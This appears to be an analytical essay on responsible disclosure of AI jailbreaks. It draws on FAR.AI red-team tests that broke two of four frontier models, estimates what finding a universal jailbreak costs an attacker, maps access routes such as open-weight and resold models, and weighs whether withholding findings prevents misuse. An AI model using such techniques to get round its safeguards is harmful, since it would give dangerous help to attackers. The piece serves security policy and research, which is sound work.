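FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 are the best measure of how far an attacker can get with public techniques. Combinations of these techniques broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

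*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that some of the ingredients for the jailbreaks it describes came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models it tested. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone cost about $24. Expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, so a person with expertise would find more.

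The dollar figures leave out some of an attacker's costs because they are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software for combining and testing techniques. FAR.AI also did not look for anyone who had carried out such an attack, so the figures only describe what an attacker could do. Four models are a small sample, but they come from four of the largest companies in the field.

All the weaknesses belonged to known classes of attack, and other developers were already using defences against each one. If that is right, the two weaker models were vulnerable because their vendors had not adopted these defences, and more secrecy from researchers would not have helped. FAR.AI stresses how much is already public but still held back some of its attacks, so it sees some value in withholding them.

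### What one more published jailbreak would change

Publishing attack methods may help people misuse AI. Criminals in 2023 sold jailbreaks much like the ones on public websites, and attackers in 2026 used software made for security testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the vendor blocks it.

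The opposite reading is that withholding one more technique changes little while so many old ones still work. An attacker whose prompt stops working can reword it, try another or switch to a weaker model. Both readings can be right, because the usefulness of a new jailbreak depends on how the attacker accesses a model.

| The attacker's route | Who describes it | What a new public jailbreak would probably add |
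|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The NCSC and CrowdStrike | Little, because the safeguards are weak or easy to remove |
| Resold access to a commercial model | The NCSC | Possibly a lot, because the vendor's safeguards still apply |
| Jailbroken model from an underground market | Axios | Something new for the seller to offer |
| Commercial model from its vendor | Anthropic | Possibly a lot, until the vendor blocks it |

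Publishing a universal jailbreak saves an attacker the cost of finding one. Based on FAR.AI's prices, that saving is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By this rough measure, withholding a jailbreak of a well-protected model is worth at least 240 times as much as withholding one for Grok.

The larger saving matters only to an attacker who needs the better-protected model. Somebody who wants a phishing email can use Grok or an open-weight model and has no reason to spend $14,000. But finding subtle flaws in well-defended software may require the skill of Fable 5, and a published jailbreak would then help an attacker a great deal. The case for restraint is therefore strongest when the jailbreak works on a model whose abilities attackers cannot get elsewhere, and it will weaken as open-weight models acquire those abilities.

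### Why the effect of restraint remains unknown

Nobody can work out from these cases how much misuse researchers have prevented. We know only about the cases that somebody detected, and detection depends heavily on how the attacker gets access to a model. Suppose 50 groups misuse a vendor's hosted model and another 50 misuse open-weight models on their own computers. If the vendor catches 20 of the first 50 and nobody catches any of the others, every known case will involve a hosted model. Jailbreaks will then seem more important to attackers than they are.

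Vendors also choose what to report. They may publish a case because it illustrates a new danger or because they handled it well, and they may withhold one that would embarrass them or help other attackers. A rise in published cases could mean more misuse, better detection or more openness.

Even complete records would not reveal where an attacker learned a method. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. If a jailbreak moved from a paper to a forum and then to an underground seller, the AI vendor would see only the seller's customers. The lack of any known case in which a criminal worked directly from a paper is therefore weak evidence that papers don't matter. A language model could also come between the paper and the attacker, since models can now rebuild many attacks from a published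 description.

There is also no comparison group to show what withholding the poems achieved, because nobody knows how many people would have misused them if Icaro Lab had published them. Studies of software flaws could compare attacks on secret flaws with attacks on published ones, although their results varied widely.

Comparing how often published and withheld jailbreaks are misused would not reliably measure how much withholding helps, because researchers mostly withhold the findings they consider most dangerous. The comparison would understate the benefit if attackers want those findings more than others, but overstate it if the findings are also harder to use, since few people would have misused them anyway. It is unclear from the known cases whether these errors cancel out or one is much larger.

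For a fairer test, a coordinator could randomly assign 60-day or 90-day embargoes to findings that researchers already intend to publish, and vendors could then count attempts to use each finding. This would measure the effect of an extra month, but it could not measure the value of withholding a jailbreak for biological weapons indefinitely, because no responsible coordinator would decide at random whether to publish one.
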